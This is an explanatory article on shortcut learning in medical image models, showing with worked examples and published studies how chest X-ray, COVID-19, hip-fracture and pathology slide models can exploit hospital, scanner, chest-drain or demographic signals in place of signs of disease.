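# Hospital, Scanner and Demographic Shortcuts in Medical Image Models, and Whether They Can Be Removed

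## What is a shortcut in a medical image model?

Medical image models are computer programs that estimate, from an X-ray, a scan or a digitised slide of tissue, how likely a patient is to have a given disease. Most are neural networks, which developers train on large collections of past images instead of programming with medical rules. A shortcut is a feature that the model relies on because it predicts the diagnosis in the training images, even though it is not a sign of the disease. The scanner that took the image, a metal marker at the edge of an X-ray, or the patient's sex can all be shortcuts. A model that relies on a shortcut may score very well at the hospitals where its developers built it, then fail elsewhere or miss disease more often in some groups of patients. *Beyond Classification* (2026), a paper on which parts of an image support a model's diagnosis, still describes shortcut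 learning as a critical failure mode in medical image analysis.

### Why training rewards any feature that predicts

A model is trained on images paired with labels. Each label records a diagnosis, which may come from a laboratory test, a specialist who looked at the image, or software that searched the written report. The network passes the image's pixels through many layers of arithmetic to produce a list of numbers called features (1,024 of them in one widely used design). The last layer multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a score between 0 and 1. A formula called the loss measures how far the scores are from the labels, and an algorithm adjusts all the network's weights slightly to lower the average loss, repeating this many thousands of times. This standard training method is called empirical risk minimisation (ERM).

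The loss only compares scores with labels, so training gives weight to any feature that brings the two closer, whether it comes from a lung or a scanner. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) showed this with a toy task, telling pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. Shape, the number of white pixels (moons were smaller) and position all separated the training pictures equally well, and the network used position. It easily classified new pictures with the same layout but could only guess once the objects moved.

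Geirhos and colleagues define a shortcut as a rule that passes tests on data like the training data and fails on data that differ systematically. This definition is a little too narrow for medicine. Doctors treat a collapsed lung with a chest drain, and the drain shows on the X-ray. A model that finds drains instead of collapsed lungs could work in every hospital that follows this practice, but it would still be useless for untreated patients in the emergency department. So a feature that a model uses is a shortcut here if it is not a sign of the disease itself, regardless of where the model fails.

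### How to measure a model

Developers hold back some labelled images and test the finished model on them. An internal test uses images from the hospitals that supplied the training data, while an external test uses images from other hospitals.

A threshold turns a model's score into a diagnosis. At a given threshold, the false negative rate is the share of ill patients whom the model classifies as healthy (underdiagnosis), and the false positive rate is the share of healthy patients whom it classifies as ill. A fairness gap is the difference in one of these rates between two groups of patients. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, needs no threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen ill patient has a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one. Ties count as half, as in the formula in *Receiver operating characteristic (ROC) movies, universal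 ROC (UROC) curves* (2019). Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1.

Prevalence is the share of patients in a hospital or group who have the disease, and some performance measures change with it. *Understanding metric-related pitfalls in image analysis validation* (2023) gives the example of an algorithm that correctly identifies 90% of ill patients and 80% of healthy ones. Its negative results are right 89% of the time when half the patients are ill, but 47% of the time when 90% are ill.

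*TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024), a reporting guideline for clinical prediction models, defines calibration as agreement between observed outcomes and the model's estimates. If a calibrated model gives a group of patients a 30% risk, about 30% of them turn out to have the disease. A model can rank patients well and still be badly calibrated, and the reverse also happens.

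### Two hospitals, worked through

Suppose hospitals A and B each supply 1,000 images, and disease prevalence is 30% at A and 2% at B. A model that recognises only the hospital could give each patient that hospital's prevalence as a score.

| | Ill | Healthy | Score for every image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital A | 300 | 700 | 0.30 |
| Hospital B | 20 | 980 | 0.02 |
| Both | 320 | 1,680 | |

There are 320 × 1,680 = 537,600 ways to pair an ill patient with a healthy one.

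- The ill patient comes from A and the healthy one from B in 300 × 980 = 294,000 pairs. The model ranks all of these correctly.
- Both come from the same hospital in 300 × 700 + 20 × 980 = 229,600 pairs. All of these are ties.
- The ill patient comes from B and the healthy one from A in 20 × 700 = 14,000 pairs. The model ranks all of these wrongly.

AUROC = (294,000 + ½ × 229,600) / 537,600 ≈ 0.76

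Within either hospital, the model gives every patient the same score, so every pair is a tie and the AUROC is exactly 0.5. Its pooled AUROC comes from comparing patients across hospitals, which accounts for 57% of the pairs but is something no doctor ever has to do. Real data can be more unbalanced. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, reached an AUROC of 0.861 by ranking chest X-rays on hospital prevalence alone.

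Training would find such a rule because it lowers the loss. A model that gave all 2,000 patients the overall prevalence of 16% would have an average cross-entropy loss of 0.440. Recognising the hospital reduces that to 0.354, a fall of 19%, without using any medical information. The resulting model is also perfectly calibrated at both hospitals, so a calibration check there would not reveal the problem. With a threshold of 10%, the model flags everyone at A and clears everyone at B. The pooled false negative rate is only 6%, but the rate at B is 100%.

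Real models usually detect some disease. Suppose one achieves an AUROC of 0.70 within each hospital, but also scores every image from A above every image from B. Its pooled AUROC is (294,000 + 0.70 × 229,600) / 537,600, or about 0.85. To avoid this inflation, Meisner, Parikh and Kerr (2019), in *Developing Biomarker Combinations in Multicenter Studies via Direct Maximization and Penalization*, recommend computing the AUROC separately in each centre and averaging the results, weighting each centre by its share of the ill patients. This centre-adjusted AUROC is 0.70 for this model and 0.5 for one that detects only the hospital.

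At hospital C, where prevalence is 10%, the empty model's scores depend on whether the images look more like hospital A's or hospital B's. If they look like A's, every patient gets a score of 0.30, three times the true average risk, and the model flags all of them. If they look like B's, it misses every ill patient. The AUROC is 0.5 either way. It can fall further if C has two machines, one producing images like A's and the other images like B's. For example, if 20% of C's ill patients but 60% of its healthy ones are scanned on the first machine, healthy patients tend to get higher scores than ill ones, and the AUROC is 0.30.

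In *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, Müller and Berens (2026) selected real chest X-rays for training so that in 95% of them the patient's sex indicated whether there was fluid around the lungs. A network trained on these images in the standard way scored an AUROC of 0.79 on the ordinary test images. On test images where they had reversed the pattern, it scored 0.46, slightly worse than guessing.

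### Where shortcuts come from, and how they tangle

Shortcuts can come from the hospital, the acquisition protocol, or demographic attributes such as self-reported race, sex and age. A hospital's equipment, tissue staining and procedures leave traces in every image, known as a hospital signature. The acquisition protocol is the choice of machine, settings and positioning for a particular patient, so it varies within a single hospital. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (2025) lists documented cases of all three kinds, including the site of a chest X-ray, the manufacturer of an MRI scanner, and sex and race in models that detect Alzheimer's disease from brain scans. A human reader could not see the cues in the Alzheimer's models.

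In practice these sources seldom come apart. A causal diagram, in which each arrow runs from a cause to its effect, shows why:

```
Patient group ─┬──────────────────► anatomy ───────────┐
               │                                       │
               ├──► Disease ──────► signs of disease ──┼──► Image
               │       │                               │
               │       ▼                               │
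               └──► Hospital ─────► scanner, protocol ─┘
```

A diagnosis should follow the middle row back from image to disease. But disease also affects which hospital a patient goes to, since doctors refer the sickest to specialist centres, and the hospital determines the scanner. Patient group affects anatomy, the risk of disease and the choice of hospital. A fuller diagram would add an arrow from disease straight to protocol, because staff X-ray the sickest patients in bed with a portable machine. Each of these routes links something in the image to the disease without passing through a sign of the disease.

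Jones and Glocker (2025), in *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases*, turn the idea into a condition. They split the image into X_Z, the features that the disease causes, and X_A, the features that reveal the patient's group. With Y for the label, a dataset is unbiased if

P(Y | X_Z, X_A) = P(Y | X_Z)

In words, once the signs of disease are known, traces of the patient's group add nothing to the prediction. The same condition can be applied to traces of the hospital. The two-hospital example violates it, because a faint shadow on a lung is more likely to mean disease at A than at B. Taking the hospital into account is statistically sound when the patients come from A and B, but it is an error when they come from C.

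Suppose next that 80% of A's patients belong to group 1 and 80% of B's to group 2, and that within each hospital both groups fall ill equally often. The empty model does not use group, but with the threshold at 10% it misses 4 of the 244 ill patients in group 1 (2%) and 16 of the 76 in group 2 (21%). This fairness gap of 19 percentage points comes from a hospital shortcut, not a demographic one. Conversely, a model that recognised only the group would reach a pooled AUROC of 0.66, even though group does not predict disease within either hospital.

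Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2019), in *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables*, found the same kind of confounding in 23,602 hip X-rays. Of the 19 patient and hospital variables they recorded, 15 were associated with fracture. Their network detected fractures with an AUROC of 0.78, and networks trained on the same images identified the scanner model almost perfectly. The team then rebuilt the test set so that patients with and without fractures were similar. Matching on age and gender barely changed the AUROC (0.76). Matching on all the patient variables, including recent falls and pain, lowered it to 0.67, and adding hospital variables such as scanner and department lowered it to 0.52, about chance. Another team's hip-fracture model stayed at 0.99 under similar matching on fewer variables, so models trained on confounded data do not always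 lose accuracy when patients are matched.

### Encoding and use

A model encodes an attribute if someone can recover it from the model's internal features, and uses the attribute if it affects the diagnosis. To test for encoding, researchers freeze the network, remove its last layer and train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict the attribute from the features that the remaining layers produce.

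Two made-up features show why the probe's success does not establish use. Let d be +1 for an ill patient and −1 for a healthy one, and let g be +1 or −1 for two groups of equal prevalence. Suppose the network's features are

x₁ = d + g and x₂ = d − g

Both features, d + g and d − g, depend on the group, and a probe that subtracts the second from the first gets 2g, so it identifies the group every time. But if the last layer adds them, the output is 2d, so the model encodes the group perfectly without using it. If the last layer's weights are instead 1 and 0.5, the output is 1.5d + 0.5g, which does depend on the group, even though the features and the probe's accuracy are the same.

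Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in image-based models for disease detection*, use a task of sorting objects by colour and by shape to argue that a successful probe is necessary but not sufficient to show that a model uses the information the probe detects. They compare the probe to a diagnostic test with 100% sensitivity and unknown specificity, where a negative result rules out use but a positive result does not confirm it. Neural networks can recognise a patient's race from a chest X-ray, but this alone does not show that a disease model uses race to make its diagnoses.

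### Two failures that are not shortcuts

A model can also fail at a new hospital because the images look different there. *Causality matters in medical imaging* (Castro, Walker and Glocker, 2019) calls this acquisition shift. In one of its examples, a team trains a model on brain scans from a high-resolution 3-tesla research scanner, and a clinic then runs it on images from a conventional 1.5-tesla machine. *RadEdit* (2023) also lists contrast, patient positioning and image markings as things that may change. This kind of failure can happen without a shortcut. If every training image came from one scanner, the model could not have learned to use differences between scanners to predict disease. It may have learned the true signs of disease but be unable to detect them in blurrier images.

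Adjusting a new hospital's images to match the original ones can help when a model does poorly there because the images look different. It helps much less when the model relies on a link between scanner and disease, because that link is missing at the new hospital. Poor results on an external test don't show which problem is the cause, and both may be. Results from the original hospitals are more informative. A pooled AUROC far above the AUROC within each hospital suggests a hospital shortcut, whereas a change in appearance at the new hospital doesn't affect either figure.

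The labels may also be biased. If doctors or software overlook a disease more often in one group, the training data will record some ill members of that group as healthy. *No Fair Lunch* (2023) warns of this in datasets with automatically generated labels, where label quality may vary between groups. *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis* (2022) explains why this is worse than a difference in age or prevalence. The relation between image and disease in the data can stay valid for everyone when groups differ in those ways, but not when label errors are specific to one group, so a model that learned the data perfectly would reproduce the errors. An internal test will not reveal the problem because its labels contain the same errors, and it may even give a lower score to a model that diagnoses the overlooked patients correctly.

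In eleven combinations of dataset and attribute, Jones and Glocker relabelled 25% of the ill patients in one group as healthy, trained disease models on the result and tested them against the original labels. Where a classifier could identify the group from the image only moderately well (AUROC below 0.9), they found no significant loss of accuracy. Where the group was easy to identify, accuracy fell for the mislabelled group and changed little for the other. Their explanation is that a network that can tell the groups apart can learn a separate rule for each, including the wrong rule for the mislabelled group. If it can't tell them apart, it has to apply one rule to everyone, and the other group's correct labels largely offset the wrong ones.

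Label error of this kind therefore depends on encoding, much as a demographic shortcut does, and it violates the same condition on the data. But a model with a shortcut has learned from correct diagnoses and linked them to the wrong feature, so new data in which that feature no longer tracks the diagnosis can expose the shortcut. When the diagnoses are wrong, more data labelled the same way will not help, and Castro and colleagues see little alternative to recalibrating the labels or re-annotating some of the images, both of which are slow.

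## How do X-ray models come to recognise the hospital instead of the disease?

A model that relies on recognising the hospital should do worse on images from another hospital, and Zech and colleagues knew of no earlier study that had tested an X-ray network this way. Unlike much of the later work, their 2018 experiments on pneumonia also varied how well the hospital predicted the disease and measured how this affected the networks.

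### Pneumonia at three hospital systems

The team gathered 158,323 frontal chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health Clinical Center (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. Pneumonia prevalence was 34.2% at Mount Sinai, 1.2% at the NIH and 1.0% in Indiana. Part of this gap is probably due to differences between the patients, because most Mount Sinai images were of inpatients too unstable to travel to the radiology department, while every Indiana patient was an outpatient. Another part is probably due to labelling, because the software used to process Mount Sinai's reports marked pneumonia as present even when a radiologist only raised it as a possibility.

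They trained the same network design on each of the two larger collections, then on both together. These are the AUROCs:

| Trained on | Tested on NIH | Tested on Mount Sinai | Tested on both, pooled | Tested on Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

Each single-hospital network did worse at the other large hospital than at its own, though its score in Indiana was not significantly different from its internal score. The combined network, in the bottom row, reached an AUROC of 0.931 on the pooled test, yet within each hospital it was no better than a network trained only on that hospital's data. The extra score came from ranking Mount Sinai patients above NIH patients, as in the two-hospital example. In Indiana, where that ranking was useless, the AUROC fell to 0.815.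 This is still higher than either single-hospital network scored there, so pooling the data may have helped a little, but Indiana had only 39 pneumonia cases and the confidence interval runs from 0.745 to 0.885.

The hospitals differ in many ways besides prevalence, so these comparisons alone can't show that prevalence was the cause. The team therefore built five cohorts, each with 10,000 patients from Mount Sinai, 10,000 from the NIH and an overall prevalence of 5%, and varied how many of the ill patients came from each hospital.

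| Prevalence at Mount Sinai | Prevalence at NIH | Internal AUROC | AUROC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

Predicting disease from the hospital alone would give an internal AUROC of 0.76 in the two most imbalanced cohorts and 0.5 in the balanced one. As the imbalance grew, the networks' internal AUROC rose, whichever hospital had more ill patients, and their AUROC in Indiana fell. This is evidence that the networks used the hospital to predict disease, since the number of ill patients stayed the same while the hospital became a better predictor. The internal rise is well beyond chance, but the fall in Indiana was measured on the same 39 cases each time, and the confidence intervals for the best and worst results there overlap.

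Zech and colleagues trained a separate network to identify the hospital an X-ray came from, and it was right for 99.95% of NIH images, 99.98% of Mount Sinai images and 95.6% of Indiana images. To find out what the network relied on, they made heat maps by dividing each of 100 NIH images into 49 regions and computing how strongly the features in each region pointed to the NIH. On average, 36 of the 49 regions were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty. The corners contributed most, where the network had picked up the metal token that technicians place on the patient to mark left or right.

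### Markers, text and the look of the image

The heat maps suggest that the tokens are only part of the problem and that covering the corners would not solve it. But heat maps are weak evidence, because the features in one region also depend on the pixels around it. Deleting the pixels is a more reliable test.

Dack and Dai (2025), in *Understanding Dataset Bias in Medical Imaging*, tested whether a network could identify which of four large public collections a chest X-ray came from: ChestX-ray14 (the NIH's images), CheXpert from Stanford, MIMIC-CXR from a Boston hospital and PadChest from Alicante in Spain. They took 100,000 images from each, converted them to the same format and size, cropped them to the lungs and put black patches over the top corners. The network still identified the right collection about 99% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. It was also right about 99% of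 the time when they blanked out everything except the heart, the lungs and the vessels next to them, and nearly 89% of the time when they used only line drawings of the organs' outlines.

The outlines contain no brightness or grain. They may reflect who the patients were, how they stood, or how software traced the organs in each hospital's images. Dack and Dai raise the possibility that the outlines reflect patient characteristics the datasets do not record.

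Brightness inside the lungs is one possible shortcut. Ong Ly, Unnikrishnan and colleagues (2024), in *Shortcut learning in medical AI hinders generalization*, isolated it by randomly shuffling the pixels of each X-ray. Shuffling destroys every shape, so no radiologist could read the result, but it keeps the overall mix of light and dark. Networks trained on shuffled MIMIC-CXR images still detected disease with an average AUROC of 0.63, and those trained on shuffled CheXpert images reached 0.57. Some of this signal could be medical, since fluid and infection whiten a lung. But a medical signal should have carried over to other hospitals at least in part, and on shuffled images from elsewhere the AUROC was between 0.45 and 0.51, close to the 0.5 expected by chance.

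### Machines, wards and positions

X-rays can also differ between departments of the same hospital. Zech and colleagues trained a network to tell portable X-rays taken on Mount Sinai's wards from those taken in its emergency department, and it made no mistakes on 6,254 test images. The team found the reason only by looking through the images by hand. The wards used Konica Minolta machines and the emergency department used Fujifilm ones, whose images the archive stored with black and white reversed and with distinctive text. Pneumonia prevalence was 41.1% on the wards and 32.8% in the emergency department, so even a model built for one hospital could use these differences to help predict pneumonia.

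The difference between portable and fixed machines is probably more important. Zech and colleagues warn that a network could give every portable X-ray a higher pneumonia score, though they did not test this. Such a network might also do well at other hospitals, because sicker patients get portable X-rays almost everywhere. The machine also tends to determine the view. A patient who can stand usually faces the detector, with the beam entering from behind (the posterior–anterior or PA view). Staff X-ray bedridden patients from the front, which makes the heart look larger. The view is therefore another clue to how ill the patient is.

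The hip-fracture model of Badgeley and colleagues is the most extreme case of reliance on hospital variables. It did no better than chance once they matched patients on these variables as well as personal ones. The hospital variables alone predicted fracture with an AUROC of 0.89, and adding the image did not improve the prediction.

Their set-up made this outcome likely, though. They took a network trained on everyday photographs and, without retraining it on fractures, condensed its 2,048 features into the ten combinations that varied most between X-rays, then fitted a simple classifier to those ten. Scanner model predicted eight of the ten better than any other recorded variable did. Details as fine as a hairline crack were unlikely to survive this process. The hip model by Gale and colleagues in Australia, which still performed well under matching, first zoomed in on the hip joint and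 kept that region at a much higher resolution. A network that can detect the fracture itself has less to gain from using scanner differences. Their model also had about twice as many training images, with fractures in 12% of them instead of 3%, and all its patients came from emergency departments, so there was less confounding to learn.

Badgeley and colleagues also warn that if a model has inferred from the image that a patient probably had a fall, a doctor who already knows about the fall will count it twice. They simulated this by combining the model's score with the patient's details as if the two were independent, and got an AUROC of 0.84, compared with 0.86 for a model that took in the image and the details together. The doctor has no way of noticing this small loss in performance.

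### COVID-19: a different source for each diagnosis

The two-hospital problem appeared in almost pure form during the COVID-19 pandemic in 2020, because few large collections contained both infected and uninfected patients from the same hospital. Developers therefore combined images from different places. One widely used collection, COVIDx, took all its negative images from a pneumonia-detection contest and its positive images from five other repositories. Ben Ahmed, Goldgof and colleagues (2021), in *Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks*, list a dozen studies that compared COVID-19 patients, whose average age was over 40, with children aged one to five, whom a network could distinguish by the size of their rib cages.

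According to Zhang, Griner and colleagues (2023), in *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee found in 2021 that when positive X-rays came from one source and negative X-rays from another, the network learned to recognise the source and lacked the predictive power needed in a real clinic. It also relied on the lead markers that show left and right. Jiménez-Sánchez, Juodelyte and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images*, report that DeGrave's team also identified the patient's position during the scan as a shortcut.

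If this explanation is right, a model that performs well should do very badly when the sources of its positive and negative images are swapped. Dhont, Wolfs and Verhaegen (2022) tested this in *Automatic coronavirus disease 2019 diagnosis based on chest radiography and deep learning*. They trained four networks on positive images from COVIDx and negative ones from BIMCV, a collection from 11 medical centres in Spain. On an internal test, the networks detected 84–94% of infected patients. When the positive images came from BIMCV and the negative ones from COVIDx, they detected only 4–8%. The swap hurt networks trained on the reverse combination less. They detected 42–80% of infected patients, but most of the patients they flagged were uninfected.

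Dhont and colleagues' heat maps often highlighted regions outside the lungs, including places where text can appear. Yet when they blanked out everything except the lungs before training on COVIDx, the results hardly changed. They conclude that the models relied on overall differences in pixel intensity, such as contrast or noise.

Zhang and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with a different method. They took 46,894 X-rays of patients with no findings, split them at random, altered the sharpness of one half and trained a network to tell the halves apart. They did the same for contrast. These networks were never trained to recognise disease, but they separated the infected from the uninfected patients in COVIDx with AUROCs of 0.84 (sharpness) and 0.81 (contrast). On three collections that medical professionals had compiled, the AUROCs were between 0.45 and 0.56, close to chance.

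The same team compared two disease models. The one trained on COVIDx scored 1.00 internally but 0.57–0.61 on outside collections. The other, trained on infected and uninfected patients from the same hospitals in the same months, scored 0.78 internally and 0.75–0.79 on outside collections, so its internal score was a better guide to its performance elsewhere.

Taking both classes from the same region does not fully solve the problem. Ben Ahmed and colleagues trained a network on COVID-19 images from Germany and images of other pneumonias from the NIH. Its AUROC was 1.00 on images from those sources and 0.38 on images from new ones, even though every image had been cropped to the lungs. When both classes came from the Valencian health system, the figures were 0.96 and 0.63, but the two classes still came from separate collections, and the pneumonia images predated the pandemic.

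Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues report that DeGrave, Janizek and Lee also concluded that testing on external data is not enough to ensure a model is reliable. An external test exposes a shortcut only if the shortcut fails on the external data. When Ben Ahmed and colleagues tested their networks on COVID-19 images from Arkansas, the Spanish-trained one recognised 88% and the German-trained one 68%. They suspected that several of their sources shared some confounders but could not say which, whereas chest drains are a shared feature that is easy to see.

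### Chest drains

In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2019), Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues examined a network trained on the NIH's images. A radiologist reviewed its mistakes and found that many of the collapsed lungs it had missed had not been treated with a chest drain. The radiologist then labelled the drains in the test set. The network's AUROC for collapsed lung was 0.94 for patients with a drain and 0.77 for those without. The overall AUROC was 0.87, and the problem was hard to see in that figure because 80% of the collapsed lungs had a drain. The network therefore performed worst on the patients who most needed a diagnosis, since an untreated collapsed lung can be fatal and a treated one is usually harmless.

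Collapsed lungs with a drain might be easier to see, in which case the gap would not prove that the network used the drain. Olesen, Weng and colleagues (2024) provide better evidence in *Slicing Through Bias*, where the networks gave higher scores to patients with a drain even among those who had no collapsed lung. Drains also seem to explain a difference in performance between the sexes that had puzzled earlier researchers. In CheXpert, 23.0% of men without a collapsed lung had a drain, compared with 14.7% of women. The AUROC differed significantly between men and women on the ordinary test set, but not after the team made drains equally common in both sexes.

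The same search identified ECG cables as a second possible shortcut, this time for atelectasis, in which part of the lung loses its air. Among patients with atelectasis, cables appeared in 99% of the group that the network classified most accurately and 50% of the group it classified least accurately. Among patients without atelectasis, the pattern reversed, to 10% and 95%. This evidence is tentative because Olesen and colleagues labelled only 100 images per group and none of them is a radiologist.

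Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues trained networks on CheXpert and tested them on both CheXpert and the NIH's images to see whether the drain shortcut would persist at another hospital. The healthy patients in every test had no drain.

| Tested on | Collapsed lungs with a drain | Collapsed lungs without a drain |
|---|---|---|
| CheXpert (internal) | 0.85 | 0.77 |
| NIH (external) | 0.81 | 0.66 |

An external test on treated patients alone would have shown a slight drop, from 0.85 to 0.81, which most developers would have accepted. For untreated patients, the score fell to 0.66. Both hospitals treat collapsed lungs with drains, so the shortcut of detecting the drain also worked at the external hospital.

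Newer designs may also rely on shortcuts. In *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026) examined a model that had learned from both X-rays and medical text. They trained a probe to detect collapsed lungs in the NIH's images, and it achieved an AUROC of 0.840 for patients with a drain and 0.812 for those without. The small gap is limited evidence that the probe ignores drains, because each figure compares ill and healthy patients with the same drain label. The drain therefore can't do much to separate them, whereas it could in the table above.

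The drain labels are also a problem. For patients without a collapsed lung, software produced the labels. It marked nearly half of these patients as having a drain, and it missed a drain in three of the five images that the team checked by eye. Pedersen and colleagues see signs of a drain shortcut in how the model's confidence changes from layer to layer, but they urge caution because of the errors in the data.

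### Four public datasets, seven networks

Rafferty, Ramaesh and Rajan repeated the comparison between hospitals on a much larger scale in *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). They trained seven network designs on each of the four collections that Dack and Dai used, and tested every network on all four. To rule out the effect of patient position, they kept only PA views. The table gives the average AUROC over six labels (five diseases and "no finding") for DenseNet-161, the design with the best internal results on three of the four collections.

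| Trained on | ChestX-ray14 | CheXpert | MIMIC-CXR | PadChest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChestX-ray14 | 0.921 | 0.516 | 0.652 | 0.723 |
| CheXpert | 0.550 | 0.848 | 0.561 | 0.766 |
| MIMIC-CXR | 0.478 | 0.501 | 0.879 | 0.490 |
| PadChest | 0.814 | 0.646 | 0.578 | 0.944 |

Thresholds transferred even less well than rankings. The seven networks trained on PadChest had an average sensitivity of at least 99% on CheXpert, but only because they flagged almost everyone, including more than 95% of the patients without the condition. Rafferty and colleagues conclude that the pair of datasets matters more than the design of the network. Their figures mostly support this, with some exceptions. Of the networks trained on CheXpert and tested on PadChest, one scored 0.54 and another scored 0.88, which was better than its internal result.

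They also trained a network to identify the collection an image came from. It was almost perfect, with an F1 score (a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms) of 0.993. *Dataset-Origin Signatures and Shortcut Learning in Screening Mammography AI* (2026) describes this ability as well documented and applies the same kind of test to three collections of mammograms. Later work has confirmed what Zech and colleagues found.

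The size of the external drop is less settled. Ong Ly and colleagues also tested networks across these collections and found much smaller drops. AUROC fell from 0.85 to 0.73 when networks moved from MIMIC-CXR to CheXpert, and from 0.79 to 0.77 in the opposite direction. They tested a different set of diseases and trained their networks differently, which may explain some of the disagreement, but AUROCs near 0.5 for the same pair of hospitals are hard to reconcile with their results.

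A drop in performance could also come from a change in the images' appearance or from faulty labels, so it doesn't show that the disease networks used the hospital. Two radiologists who reviewed a sample of the CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR labels for Rafferty and colleagues disagreed with a substantial share of them. Separating these causes would require varying the disease prevalence at each hospital while keeping everything else the same, as in the five cohorts of 2018.

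## What happens when tissue-slide models meet a new hospital?

A model can do worse at a new hospital because it relied on the signatures of its training hospitals, or because the new images look different. Two pathology benchmarks help separate these causes. In Camelyon17-WILDS, every hospital has equal numbers of tumour and normal images, so recognising the hospital doesn't help a model find tumours. With PathoROB, researchers varied the strength of the link between hospital and diagnosis, much as Zech and colleagues did for pneumonia, and measured how much accuracy fell.

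### From tissue to pixels

Pathologists diagnose most cancers by examining thin slices of tissue under a microscope. A technician preserves the tissue in a fixative, usually formalin, embeds it in wax to make it firm enough to cut, and shaves off slices a few thousandths of a millimetre thick. Unstained tissue is nearly transparent, so the laboratory dyes each slice, usually with haematoxylin, which turns cell nuclei blue-purple, and eosin, which turns most other structures pink. A scanner then photographs the whole slide at high magnification, and the image can take up several gigabytes.

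Each of these steps adds to the hospital signature. Thicker slices take up more dye, and laboratories use different dye recipes and leave tissue in the dyes for different lengths of time. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) lists differences in scanner optics, resolution, compression and image-processing software as sources of variation. Some of the differences are easy to see. In *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models*, Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens (2026) show lymph-node tissue from two Dutch hospitals side by side, and the images from Utrecht are markedly more purple than those from Nijmegen.

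A whole slide is too large for most networks to process at once, so developers cut it into small squares called patches. One slide yields thousands of patches that share the same dye and scanner. A dataset can therefore contain a huge number of patches from only a few slides and hospitals.

### Camelyon17-WILDS

In *WILDS*, Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) assembled ten datasets for testing how well models perform on data that differ from their training data. One of them, Camelyon17-WILDS, has 455,954 patches from 50 slides of lymph nodes, to which breast cancer often spreads. Five hospitals in the Netherlands supplied ten slides each, and pathologists outlined the tumours by hand. Each patch is 96 pixels wide, just under a tenth of a millimetre, and is labelled as tumour if any pixel in its central 32 × 32 square lies inside an outline.

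| Part of the dataset | Hospitals | Slides | Patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Three | 30 | 302,436 |
| Internal test | The same three | The same 30 | 33,560 |
| Validation | A fourth | 10 | 34,904 |
| External test | A fifth | 10 | 85,054 |

Developers use the fourth hospital to choose settings and decide when to stop training, then test the finished model on the fifth. Koh and colleagues picked the fifth for testing because its patches looked the most different from those of the other hospitals.

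A common network design, trained from scratch in the standard way, averaged 93.2% accuracy on the internal test, 84.9% at the validation hospital and 70.3% at the test hospital over ten runs with different random seeds. Half of the patches contain tumour, so guessing would score 50%. The network beat guessing by 43 points on the internal test but by only 20 points at the test hospital. Three training methods meant to handle such changes in data (CORAL, IRM and Group DRO) scored no higher there.

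The ten runs also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 5.2 points on the internal test, 3.1 at the validation hospital and 6.4 at the test hospital. Some of the networks did well everywhere, but Koh and colleagues found no reliable way to identify them using only the training and validation data. A developer would need labelled images from the new hospital to know which network to install. The variation also makes single runs nearly useless for comparing methods, so the team asks anyone who submits a result to train the model ten times.

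To check whether the fifth hospital's patches were simply harder to classify, the team moved one of its ten slides into the training set and tested on the other nine. Accuracy on those nine rose from 71.0% to 82.9%, so much of the original drop must have come from unfamiliar images. But the standard deviation between runs was now 9.8 points, so adding a slide did not make the networks dependable.

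### What the benchmark cannot measure

Acquisition shift explains the drop at the fifth hospital better than a hospital shortcut does. The networks learned what tumours look like with three hospitals' dyes and scanners, and recognised them less well with another hospital's. Within each hospital, Koh and colleagues randomly sampled as many normal patches as there were tumour patches, so a network that recognised only the hospital would have an accuracy of 50% and an AUROC of 0.5. Unlike in the two-hospital example, training did not reward recognising the hospital, so the drop is not evidence of a hospital shortcut.

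The network could still have learned a shortcut from individual slides, because tumour and normal patches were balanced within each hospital but not within each slide. The team kept almost every tumour patch, so a slide with a large tumour can contribute mostly tumour patches, and a slide with a small tumour mostly normal ones. The internal test patches come from the same 30 slides as the training patches, so a network that recognised individual slides by their colour could use that to guess the label. Neighbouring patches also overlap, so the internal test can include pixels the network saw in training. Either problem would inflate the internal test result of 93.2%.

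The true drop from changing hospital may therefore be smaller than the 23 points between 93.2% and 70.3%. The experiment with the moved slide found a gap of 12 points, and it avoids both problems because the nine test slides were not used in training. But 12 points is probably too low, because Koh and colleagues expect that the networks would have done even better with more than one slide from the fifth hospital.

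The external test is effectively much smaller than its 85,054 patches suggest. They come from ten slides, and patches from one slide share a patient, a dye and a scanner, so they are far from independent. The standard deviation between runs reflects variation in training but not in which slides or hospital the team chose. The gap of nearly 15 points between the fourth and fifth hospitals suggests that the choice of hospital matters a lot. Part of that gap arises because the team stopped training when accuracy at the fourth hospital was highest, which inflates the result there.

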